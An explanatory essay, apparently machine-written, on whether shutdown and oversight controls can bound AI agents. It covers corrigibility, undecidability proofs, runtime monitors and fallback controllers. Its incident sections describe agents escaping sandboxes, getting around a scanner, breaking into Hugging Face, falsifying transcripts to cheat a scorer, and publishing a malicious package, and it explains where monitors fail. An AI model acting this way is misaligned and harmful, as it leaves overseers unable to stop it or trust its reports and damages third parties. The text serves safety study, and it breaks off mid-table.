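# Shutdown and oversight controls as a way to bound advanced AI

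## The proposal and its alternatives

Shutdown and oversight controls let people watch an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it runs, stop it, and correct its behaviour or goals. They matter most for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Today's agents are usually built on a language model. Suppose an operator gives an agent a task that takes several days and sets no rules for how to do it, but can still see what the agent is doing, stop it, and correct it. Are those powers enough to prevent serious harm?

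OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case close to this one. OpenAI was testing a model internally that could work unsupervised for very long periods. One evaluation asked it to find ways of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them in a public code repository. The agent followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then publishing its results. In another task, a scanner blocked one of the agent's actions, and the agent found a way around it. OpenAI paused access to the model, built a monitor that reviews a whole run and can halt it, and gave users a better view of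 their sessions before restoring limited access.

### Three ways to bound a system

OpenAI relied on three kinds of limits. The sandbox restricted what the agent could do. The scanner and the approval prompts required permission for particular actions. The monitor did not block the agent's attempts, but it let people notice them and stop the agent.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted "capability control", or limits on a system's abilities, with attempts to shape its motives. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* lists his four main methods of capability control. Boxing minimizes the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest, for instance by discounting future rewards so heavily that a long-term plan is not worth the short-term risk of detection. Stunting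 limits the system's abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary.

Boxing and stunting share the same problems. A system has to interact with the world to be useful, small channels are hard to close, and a strong system may infer a great deal from very little information. A limit that holds for one model also may not hold for the next; it was OpenAI's earlier models that gave up when the sandbox blocked them. Tripwires fit awkwardly in Bostrom's list because they leave the system's abilities in place and rely on detection followed by shutdown. They belong at least as much with the powers to monitor a system and stop it.

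A permission regime allows a system to act only in ways that someone has approved beforehand, either case by case or by a list. Because the check comes before the act, nobody has to intervene quickly. But the regime causes delay and prevents some uses. It also has the problem that OpenAI encountered with its scanner: an approval system checks one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

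Some users are already moving away from approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and with Claude Code, its coding agent. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Coders can usually undo a mistake, though, so their habits are weak evidence of what is prudent for an agent that moves money or runs laboratory equipment.

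A control set is a short, fixed list of powers to observe, stop and correct an AI system. People can test each power separately. "Stop" covers any act that halts a running system or one of its activities, from ending a single session to cutting off its electricity. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require certain companies to maintain a technical means of shutdown.

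### Why a short list appeals

An operator can test each control in a set fairly simply, for example by ordering a stop and timing how long the agent keeps running, or by planting a known misdeed in a log and checking whether the monitor flags it. There is no comparable test of whether a system's goals are right in every situation it will ever meet.

Shutdown and oversight controls also let designers avoid having to specify human values in full. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect that programmers will not specify complex goals perfectly at the first attempt. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, grants that an agent that always did what people want would also shut down when they wanted it to. He turns to a shutdown button because no simple formula captures what people prefer in each situation, and because engineers have little idea what goes on inside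 deep learning systems. He adds that people's wants may change, and a button would let them retire the agents that serve their old wants and build new ones.

A middle course would be to build a system that is still learning what people value and obeys an order to stop because it treats the order as evidence about those values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this approach in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a system tries to learn a person's goals while serving them. The paper constructs scenarios in which programmers make an error in the range of goals the system considers possible, and this error removes the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The safeguard can therefore fail when programmers have made a mistake, which is when it is needed. A shutdown mechanism that works regardless of what the system has learned does not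 have this weakness.

This saves only part of the work, however, because somebody still has to use human values to judge, case by case, when to use the powers. A set of controls also bounds only the system it is attached to. *Superintelligence 13* remarks that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay the problem until somebody less careful runs an unconstrained system, and this applies equally to a stop button.

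### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that turning off a dangerous AI need be so hard, because people could pull the plug by hand or, if necessary, shut down the power station. He is plainly right about some systems. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent them. But an agent that can disable its off-switch, copy itself to new servers or make threats could resist shutdown, and it would have a reason to, because it can achieve most goals better if it keeps running.

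Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
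4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Thornley's shutdown problem is the narrower one of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues explain why the agent must not try to cause the press. If shutdown is rewarding enough, an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. The agent must also be competent, because if the only agents that are safe to switch off are useless, developers may choose useful ones that lack this safety.

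Other writers set different requirements. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since it might be good for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey and Everitt go further with a standard called shutdown instructability, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises. Their agent always shuts down on request, it ensures that a request arrives whenever continuing would be expected to do more harm than good, and shutting it down never does harm. The last condition matters because an agent halfway through rebuilding a hospital's patient database may do more damage by halting than by finishing, so a control set needs a safe way to stop as well as a quick one.

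Soares and colleagues would also object to a control set that stood alone. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators and lacks only the means, because a system smarter than its designers might find a way around limits they thought were secure. They want an agent in which the incentive never arises. Defenders of a control set have to argue that external controls are still worth having while nobody knows how to build such an agent, and that people can determine whether those controls still work on a given system.

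### What "meaningfully bound" means

No one can judge whether a set of controls bounds an AI system without first defining failure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that the term "loss of control" appears in a Californian statute, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and companies' safety policies, but that policymakers still lack a shared and usable definition of it. A claim that a set of controls meaningfully bounds a system should therefore state which harms it covers, over what period, against how capable a system, and with what probability of failure.

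The problem depends heavily on which harm the controls are meant to prevent. Thorstad asks only that agents honour requests to stop where their actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. An agent that ignored a shutdown notice to finish a list of sums would pass his test but fail Thornley's. A company may care about much smaller harms, such as a leak of customer records. The agent's capability also matters, because a control that suffices for MuZero may not suffice for an agent that can find holes in its sandbox.

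The period matters because small risks accumulate. If a control set fails in a fraction *q* of dangerous episodes, and *N* independent episodes occur in the period, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and a hundred episodes a year, that chance is about 63 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent a year requires the control set to fail in at most about one episode in ten thousand. These figures assume that *q* stays constant, which may not hold because an agent that has found a blind spot can use it again.

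### The stopping-time condition

An agent that is willing to be shut down can still do lasting damage before anyone asks it to shut down. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an essay that proposes reducing corrigibility to not resisting shutdown, lists disastrous things a corrigible AI could do without any such resistance, such as starting a nuclear war. The essay treats irreversible acts as a separate problem, to be solved by giving the system a preference for outcomes that people can reverse. A control set contains no such preference, so it has to rely on stopping the system quickly.

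Stopping time is the time to notice a danger, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to cut the system off. Harm is irreversible once a stop can no longer prevent or undo it. If both clocks start at the first dangerous act, a stop prevents the harm only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>cut</sub> < *t*<sub>irreversible</sub>.

All four quantities vary between episodes, so the probability of failure is the probability that the left side is at least as large as the right.

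An OpenAI procedure gives the condition a realistic time scale. In July 2026, the company's agents escaped their controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the procedure that followed, a monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If deciding takes those 30 minutes, noticing takes 15 and cutting off takes 5, the total is 50 minutes. On these assumptions, a break-in that needs a day of preparation is a slow harm, and the publication of a confidential file that strangers copy within ten minutes is a fast one.

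| Minutes from the first dangerous act | Slow harm: break-in | Fast harm: published file |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 15 | 15 |
| Time to decide | 30 | 30 |
| Time to cut off | 5 | 5 |
| Stopping time | 50 | 50 |
| Time until irreversible | 1,440 | 10 |
| Result | 1,390 to spare | 40 too late |

The estimate of a day for the slow harm has some support. OpenAI says its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. For the fast harm, noticing alone takes longer than the ten minutes available, so an instant decision and cut-off would not help. If software made the decision instantly, and noticing and cutting off took a minute each, the shutdown would come with eight minutes to spare. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, but even that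 would not stop an act that is over in seconds, such as an irreversible bank transfer.

A long warning does not guarantee that anyone will stop the system in time either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff looked into it and concluded that the evaluation could continue. One mistaken all-clear like this can use up weeks. A monitor can also detect a problem without stopping it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which describes the service to outside developers, says that the system can block further execution for some kinds of request, while for others it can send an alert but does not halt the conversation. Even when it blocks execution, it does not undo what the agent has already done.

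The agent's conduct affects every term on the left. Concealment lengthens the time to notice, a plausible excuse lengthens the time to decide, and a spare copy on another server lengthens the time to cut off. The criteria of Soares and colleagues matter in practice for a control set because an agent that meets them does not lengthen the stopping time that the monitors, staff and machinery can achieve. An agent that violates them can make a stopping time measured in a calm rehearsal useless as a guide to a real shutdown.

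Once the deadline has passed, the options are poor. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that, despite all the work on alignment and prevention, very little addresses what to do after a system has begun to operate outside human control. OpenAI's agent gave a harmless preview of this problem when it published a result against instructions. The company quickly closed the post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and used its method in their own entries, including one from another company's AI model. Only a sandbox that held, or an approval step the agent could not bypass, would have kept the result private.

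## Whether control is possible in principle

Some researchers argue that people could not keep control of a sufficiently advanced AI, however quickly they reacted. Yampolskiy (2020) makes this case at length in *On Controllability of AI*. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He observes that AI safety research assumes this problem has a solution, although nobody has proved that it does, and he puts the burden of proof on those who make the assumption.

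### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops at once when told to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by stopping at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because it believes a workout would benefit the passenger.

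Yampolskiy argues that none of these kinds of control gives people both control and safety with complete certainty. He uses a logical paradox to argue against explicit control. For delegated control, he considers the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that those improved people would not be us, so an AI that served them would not be under our control. Implicit and aligned control lie between explicit and delegated control, and each gives up some control for some safety or the reverse.

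From this he concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100 per cent safe. The paper is less clear about how much that matters. He writes that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. Yet he also says that a system that traded some capability for some control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, and he ends by urging more safety research because it makes AI safer in proportion to the effort. Someone who defends a set of controls can accept both of these later claims.

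The argument is also narrower than its conclusion. Yampolskiy analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method that could control this system could control any simpler one. But a proof that the worst case is uncontrollable does not show that simpler systems, such as coding agents, are uncontrollable too. Yampolskiy himself says that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between, including the agents that companies run today, to future work.

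He also holds that every security system eventually fails. This is right if the yearly chance of failure stays constant, because small risks then accumulate towards certainty, but the yearly chance can fall. If a set of controls has a 1 per cent chance of failing in its first year and engineers halve that chance every year afterwards, the total chance of failure stays below 2 per cent, however long the system runs. Engineers may not improve the controls that fast, especially if the AI systems are improving too, but that is an engineering question that no proof in the paper settles.

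Much of the paper collects impossibility results from other fields, and several of them concern something harder than shutting a system down. One is a proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be equally intelligent. But a person who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still predict that it will stop playing when the power goes off. Another is the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is, roughly, that a regulator's responses must be as varied as the disturbances it has to counter. People might well have too few responses to steer a superintelligence towards good outcomes, but they need only one to switch it off, though they still have to know when to use it.

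Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that the "global" control problem has no solution, because someone could take an AI with proven safeguards, remove them and distribute the altered version. This limit applies to any set of controls, since controls bound only the system they are attached to. The proof does not show that the safeguards fail on the original AI.

### The "Disobey!" paradox

The argument against explicit control resembles the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, so whatever it does, it fails to follow an order, and the control is incomplete.

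The paradox shows that no machine can obey every possible command. A perfectly loyal soldier would fail the same test, because the fault lies in the command. A control set needs only a fixed list of commands that the machine can carry out, such as "stop", "show the log" and "restore yesterday's version". The paradox depends on a command that refers to its own obedience, and the list need not include one. Two commands on the list could still conflict, if one person orders a stop while another orders the system to carry on, but a rule that "stop" takes priority resolves this. Cutting the electricity does not depend on the machine interpreting an instruction.

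The car on the highway is a better objection. Stopping immediately in fast traffic could kill the passenger, but a car that chooses when to stop can delay. Designers could put both "halt now" and "pull over" on the list and let the passenger choose, but they would then have to specify "pull over" well enough for the car to do it reliably. That is a hard engineering problem with a clear goal for a car, but it may not be clear what pulling over would mean for an agent with unfinished work on several servers.

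### The undecidability argument

A more formal argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that whether a program will finish or loop forever is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would loop forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and it would finish if the procedure predicted that it would loop forever. The prediction would be wrong in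 both cases, so no such procedure exists.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this result to AI agents. Nayebi proposes a ranked set of safety objectives for an agent, but an attacker could overwrite them, which raises the question of whether anyone could check the altered agent. Here a breach is any violation of corrigibility, such as disabling the off-switch. Write *A* for an agent and *E* for the environment it acts in. The dangerous pairs form the set

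EVERBAD = { (*A*, *E*) : Pr[*A* in *E* ever commits a breach] > 0 }.

Nayebi's Proposition 4 states that no procedure can decide, for every pair, whether it belongs to this set. The proof has five steps:

1. Assume that there is a checker which takes any agent and environment, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the agent could ever commit a breach.
2. Take an arbitrary program *P*. Nobody needs to know whether *P* halts.
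3. Build an agent that commits a breach if *P* halts and otherwise does nothing, and put it in a dummy environment.
4. This agent is dangerous exactly if *P* halts, so the checker's answer about the agent is also an answer about *P*.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *P*. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker does not exist.

Researchers have proposed using AI to help people evaluate AI, for instance by having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Nayebi argues that even a checker with access to the transcripts of any such method could not certify every agent as safe for all time.

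Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use nearly the same construction for harm to humans. Their program runs an arbitrary program *T* and, if *T* halts, runs a routine that harms people. Anyone who could always predict the harm could always predict whether *T* halts. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further than the theorem.

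"Containing" a machine here strictly means preventing it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not one that errs only by blocking harmless programs. For example, an operator could refuse to run any program unless a proof that it is harmless is found within an hour. If the definition of harm and the proofs are sound, the operator runs no harmful programs but also refuses many harmless ones. Whether such a filter is useful depends on how many it refuses, which the theorem does not establish.

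Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that people can work with approximate solutions. They write that, in the best case, the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful would be arbitrarily small but still above zero. The earlier preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), gives the same proof without this concession.

### Restricting the system

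Nayebi lists three ways to proceed despite the result. Developers can restrict themselves to a class of agents for which the question is decidable, accept probabilistic guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response instead of absolute verification. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents, but others have defended that option.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have verified that a particular operating system does what its specification requires.

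Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, an example that now partly supports CSER. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all very simple machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021, about 40 five-state machines were still believed, but not proved, to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The undecidability of the general problem did not prevent an answer in this case, but finding it took decades, even though these machines are vastly simpler than any modern AI.

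CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence has to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose calculations that serve their purposes, and engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that restricted programs would not help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. That seems doubtful, because solving a hard problem does not usually require running programs that nobody can analyse. But the assumption fits coding agents fairly well, because they write new programs and run them. An operator can still limit how long each program runs and what it can access.

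*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in undecidable ways. CSER's reply applies here too, since a system that could run an unpredictable program may never do so. But CSER grants that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and that this is a serious source of risk.

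Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no verifier can judge every AI. They propose a restricted class of systems, built from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combined only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody has to test for it afterwards.

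Melo and colleagues discuss halting more than any other property. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, a tester could in principle run all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and check each output. Whether every output passes the check is therefore decidable, but testing them all is infeasible in practice because even a 100-bit input has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output with a "judge" function while the system is in use. If an output fails, the system returns a substitute that is certain to pass. This guarantees that every returned output satisfies the judge, but it requires more computation and sometimes gives a worse answer.

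The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. The guarantee of halting also covers only one pass through the network. An agent calls the network repeatedly, using tools and keeping notes between calls, and this loop can continue indefinitely unless somebody limits it. Halting doesn't make a system harmless either, since a single output can order a bank transfer. A built-in limit is still worth including among the controls because it ends a run even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

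### Checking a finite number of steps

The problem becomes decidable if the checker only has to look a fixed number of steps, *H*, ahead. If the agent is deterministic, the checker can simulate it for *H* steps and see whether it commits a breach. If chance plays a part, the checker can repeat the simulation and count the runs with a breach.

In Proposition 5, Nayebi turns this into a test that runs in a practical amount of time. A verifier runs many independent simulations of the agent in its environment, each *H* steps long, and records whether each one contained a breach. The verifier then adds random noise to the records to protect private data and averages them. The agent passes if the average is below one quarter. Nayebi also argues that the check can be done without revealing anything but the verdict, so a company would not have to disclose its model's internal parameters.

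This test can pass agents that do not meet the definition it is meant to check. Nayebi calls an agent safe if the probability of a breach within *H* steps is exactly zero. An agent that commits a breach in one run in ten is unsafe by this definition, but it will almost always pass, because its average will settle near 0.1. A lower threshold would help, but no number of simulations can establish a probability of exactly zero. If the true breach rate is *r*, the chance that *N* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To rule out a breach rate of one in ten thousand or more with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a breach.

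The test also depends on a simulation that is close enough to reality. This is plausible for an agent that works in a sealed code repository, but much less so for one that writes to strangers, because the simulation would have to reproduce their replies. An agent that can tell the simulation from real use may behave well only in the simulation. The verifier also has to recognise a breach from the record of a run. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility makes this harder because it forbids any move that increases the expected loss of human control, and such an increase may not show up as a single visible event.

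The remaining limit is *H* itself. Nayebi has in mind an *H* about as long as current red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These run to thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's long-running model worked for far longer than that, and a clean result for *H* steps is no evidence about what an agent will do later if it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. An operator could end every session after *H* steps and start the next one from a state that people have checked. This would keep the agent within the tested range if it could not leave notes for later sessions, but the operator would lose much of the benefit of an agent that can work for days.

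### What a monitor can enforce

Turing's theorem limits what people can predict about a program before running it, but a monitor that watches the program while it runs does not need that prediction. In the earlier example, an agent commits a breach if the program *P* halts. Nobody can say in general whether *P* will ever halt, but a monitor can let *P* run indefinitely and block the forbidden act if the agent attempts it.

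The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of this method in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that observe a program one step at a time, cannot foresee its later steps, and can only halt it if the next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any breach of it can be recognised at a definite moment. More exactly, if a run breaks the requirement, then there is a number *i* such that every run with the same first *i* steps breaks it too. No later step can repair the breach, so a monitor gains nothing by waiting for more evidence.

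A monitor can enforce a requirement of this form only if it can detect a breach from the steps it observes and block the next step. The program must also be unable to disable the monitor or act unobserved.

A monitor placed between an agent and the bank can enforce the rule "never pay out over $10,000 unsigned". It checks each payment for its amount and a valid signature, and halts the agent before an unsigned payment over the limit goes through. It doesn't need to know why the agent is making the payment. The agent could get around this rule by making five payments of $9,999, but the monitor can enforce a stricter rule that limits the total of unsigned payments in a day. To do so it must keep a running total, which Schneider's result allows. A monitor with memory can therefore catch some of the sequences that an approval system would miss if it checked each action separately.

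"Never mislead" also forbids something bad, but it may be impossible to enforce from the log alone. Whether a statement misleads depends on the facts, what the reader already believes and what the agent has left out, and these need not appear in the log. A company can train a classifier to flag statements that look misleading and halt the agent when it flags one, but this enforces a different rule, "never say anything that this classifier flags". The classifier's error rate measures how often the two rules disagree.

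"Finish the task" fails for a more basic reason. However long the agent has taken, it might still finish, so at no point has it definitely broken the requirement. If the monitor halts the agent, the task never gets done. Adding a deadline creates a definite moment of breach, but halting the agent still does not get the work done on time.

Some requirements cannot be judged from a single run. One is that the agent behaves the same whether or not it believes people are watching. Any one run could come from an honest agent, so only a comparison between runs could reveal a violation. This requirement is important because testing relies on it, but a halting monitor cannot enforce it.

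| Requirement | Definite moment of breach? | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay out over $10,000 unsigned | Yes, when the payment goes through | Yes, if every payment passes through the monitor |
| Never mislead | Often none that the log reveals | Only a substitute rule, with errors |
| Finish the task | None | No, because halting prevents completion |
| Finish the task by noon | Yes, at noon | No, because halting does not get the work done |
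| Behave the same when unobserved | None within a single run | No |

The payment rule suits a control set because people can test it directly by attempting a forbidden payment. But people want much more from an agent than enforceable rules can cover, and the most general wish, that it do no harm, has the same difficulty as "never mislead".

Programmers have started to build monitors of this kind for language-model agents. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, presents a language for writing rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response such as stopping the action or asking the user. In their evaluation, the rules prevented unsafe executions in more than 90 per cent of coding-agent cases. Such rules are useful for everyday mistakes but far from a guarantee, because somebody has to foresee the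 dangerous action and describe it in terms the program can check.

The filter of Melo and colleagues goes slightly beyond Schneider's monitor because it can replace an output as well as block it. Replacement lets the system continue tasks that should not be interrupted, but it does not help with recognising a bad output.

The scanner that OpenAI's agent circumvented shows that an agent may find a route around a monitor. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent very few channels to the outside and monitoring all of them. The monitor may itself contain errors, and Yampolskiy quotes the objection that a software filter brings back the problem of validating software. But validating the monitor is a smaller problem, because a monitor that compares an amount with a limit and checks a signature is a short, specific program, and engineers know how to verify such programs.

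### Falling back on a simpler controller

Halting is a poor response when the system is a car at full speed or an aircraft in flight. Control engineers can handle such cases with the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. A decision module switches to the simple controller before it is too late to recover.

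To know when it is too late, engineers calculate a recoverable region. Let *x* stand for the state of the machine, such as its position, speed and tilt. The engineers look for a function *V*(*x*), comparable to an amount of energy, which never increases while the simple controller is in charge. They then choose a limit *c* and define the region as

*R* = { *x* : *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* },

with *c* small enough that every state in *R* is safe. If the simple controller takes over anywhere in *R*, then *V* cannot rise above *c*, so the machine stays in *R* and remains safe. The decision module estimates where the complex controller's next command would take the machine. If the result lies inside *R*, the command goes ahead, and if not, the simple controller takes over.

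The proof does not depend on how the complex controller works. Even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands, or is trying to crash the machine, the machine stays in *R* as long as the model of the machine is accurate and the switch works. In this case, a small trusted mechanism bounds an untrusted system. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

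Nobody knows a comparable region of recoverable states for general AI agents. Engineers can describe an aircraft with a modest list of numbers and equations for how they change. The state of the world around a general agent includes files on other companies' servers, any copies the agent has made of itself, and what the people it has written to now believe. No equation predicts how all of this will change, so nobody can calculate which states are recoverable. Control theory's methods for computing the least restrictive supervisor of a system also do not carry over directly, because they need a complete model of the events that can occur.

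An agent also has no general equivalent of the simple controller, which in an aircraft can fly level. Even halting an agent can do harm, as with the half-rebuilt hospital database. An aircraft usually approaches the edge of its recoverable region gradually enough for the decision module to react, but there may be no time to react when an agent can go from a harmless state to an irreversible one with a single message.

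Designers can still create small recoverable regions on purpose. If a coding agent works on a copy of a repository inside a sandbox, and the operator saves a snapshot every few minutes, the simple controller is a short script that stops the agent and restores the last snapshot. The region consists of all the states from which that script works. The agent can write terrible code or delete every file and stay inside the region. It leaves when it sends something out of the sandbox, damages the snapshots or disables the script, so the monitor has to block these acts before they happen.

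## Noticing a dangerous system in time

A monitor can block an act in advance only if somebody has foreseen it and written a rule against it. Operators can order a stop to anything else only after it has begun and they have noticed it. Their evidence comes from logs of the agent's actions, automated monitors that search those logs, the reasoning many models write out as they work, and reports from victims. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, and the published accounts show how well each kind of evidence worked.

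### Where the evidence comes from

Logs are the fullest record of what an agent did, but they are usually too long for people to read in time. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the same attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drawing on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their runs. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

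An agent may also falsify its log. The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, an operator is safer recording an agent's actions from outside the environment where the agent works.

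A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI reports that its models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive automated graders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which the model Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package. The model wrote that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and published the package.

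Anthropic saw no evidence in these runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own, so a monitor that searched the reasoning only for malicious intentions might have found nothing. It would have had something to flag if it had also searched for doubts about whether a target was real. In four other runs, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising in its reasoning that the target company was real.

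A model's written reasoning helps people notice a dangerous system sooner only if a person or program reads it during the run. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding agents and had paid less attention to research workloads, where the July attack began. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

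The victim of an attack by an AI system can notice it even when the system's developer has not. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the July attack with a language model that sorts security data and picks out unusual signals. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it still did not know which model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

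But victims can only report harm that has already begun, and many never notice it. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not detected the break-ins.

### The delays in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of these incidents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could cheat it.

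Anthropic's incidents involved six runs in which Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an evaluation partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. A malicious package from another run was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a third case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

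| What happened | Began | Noticed | By whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission | 26 May | Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Little or none |
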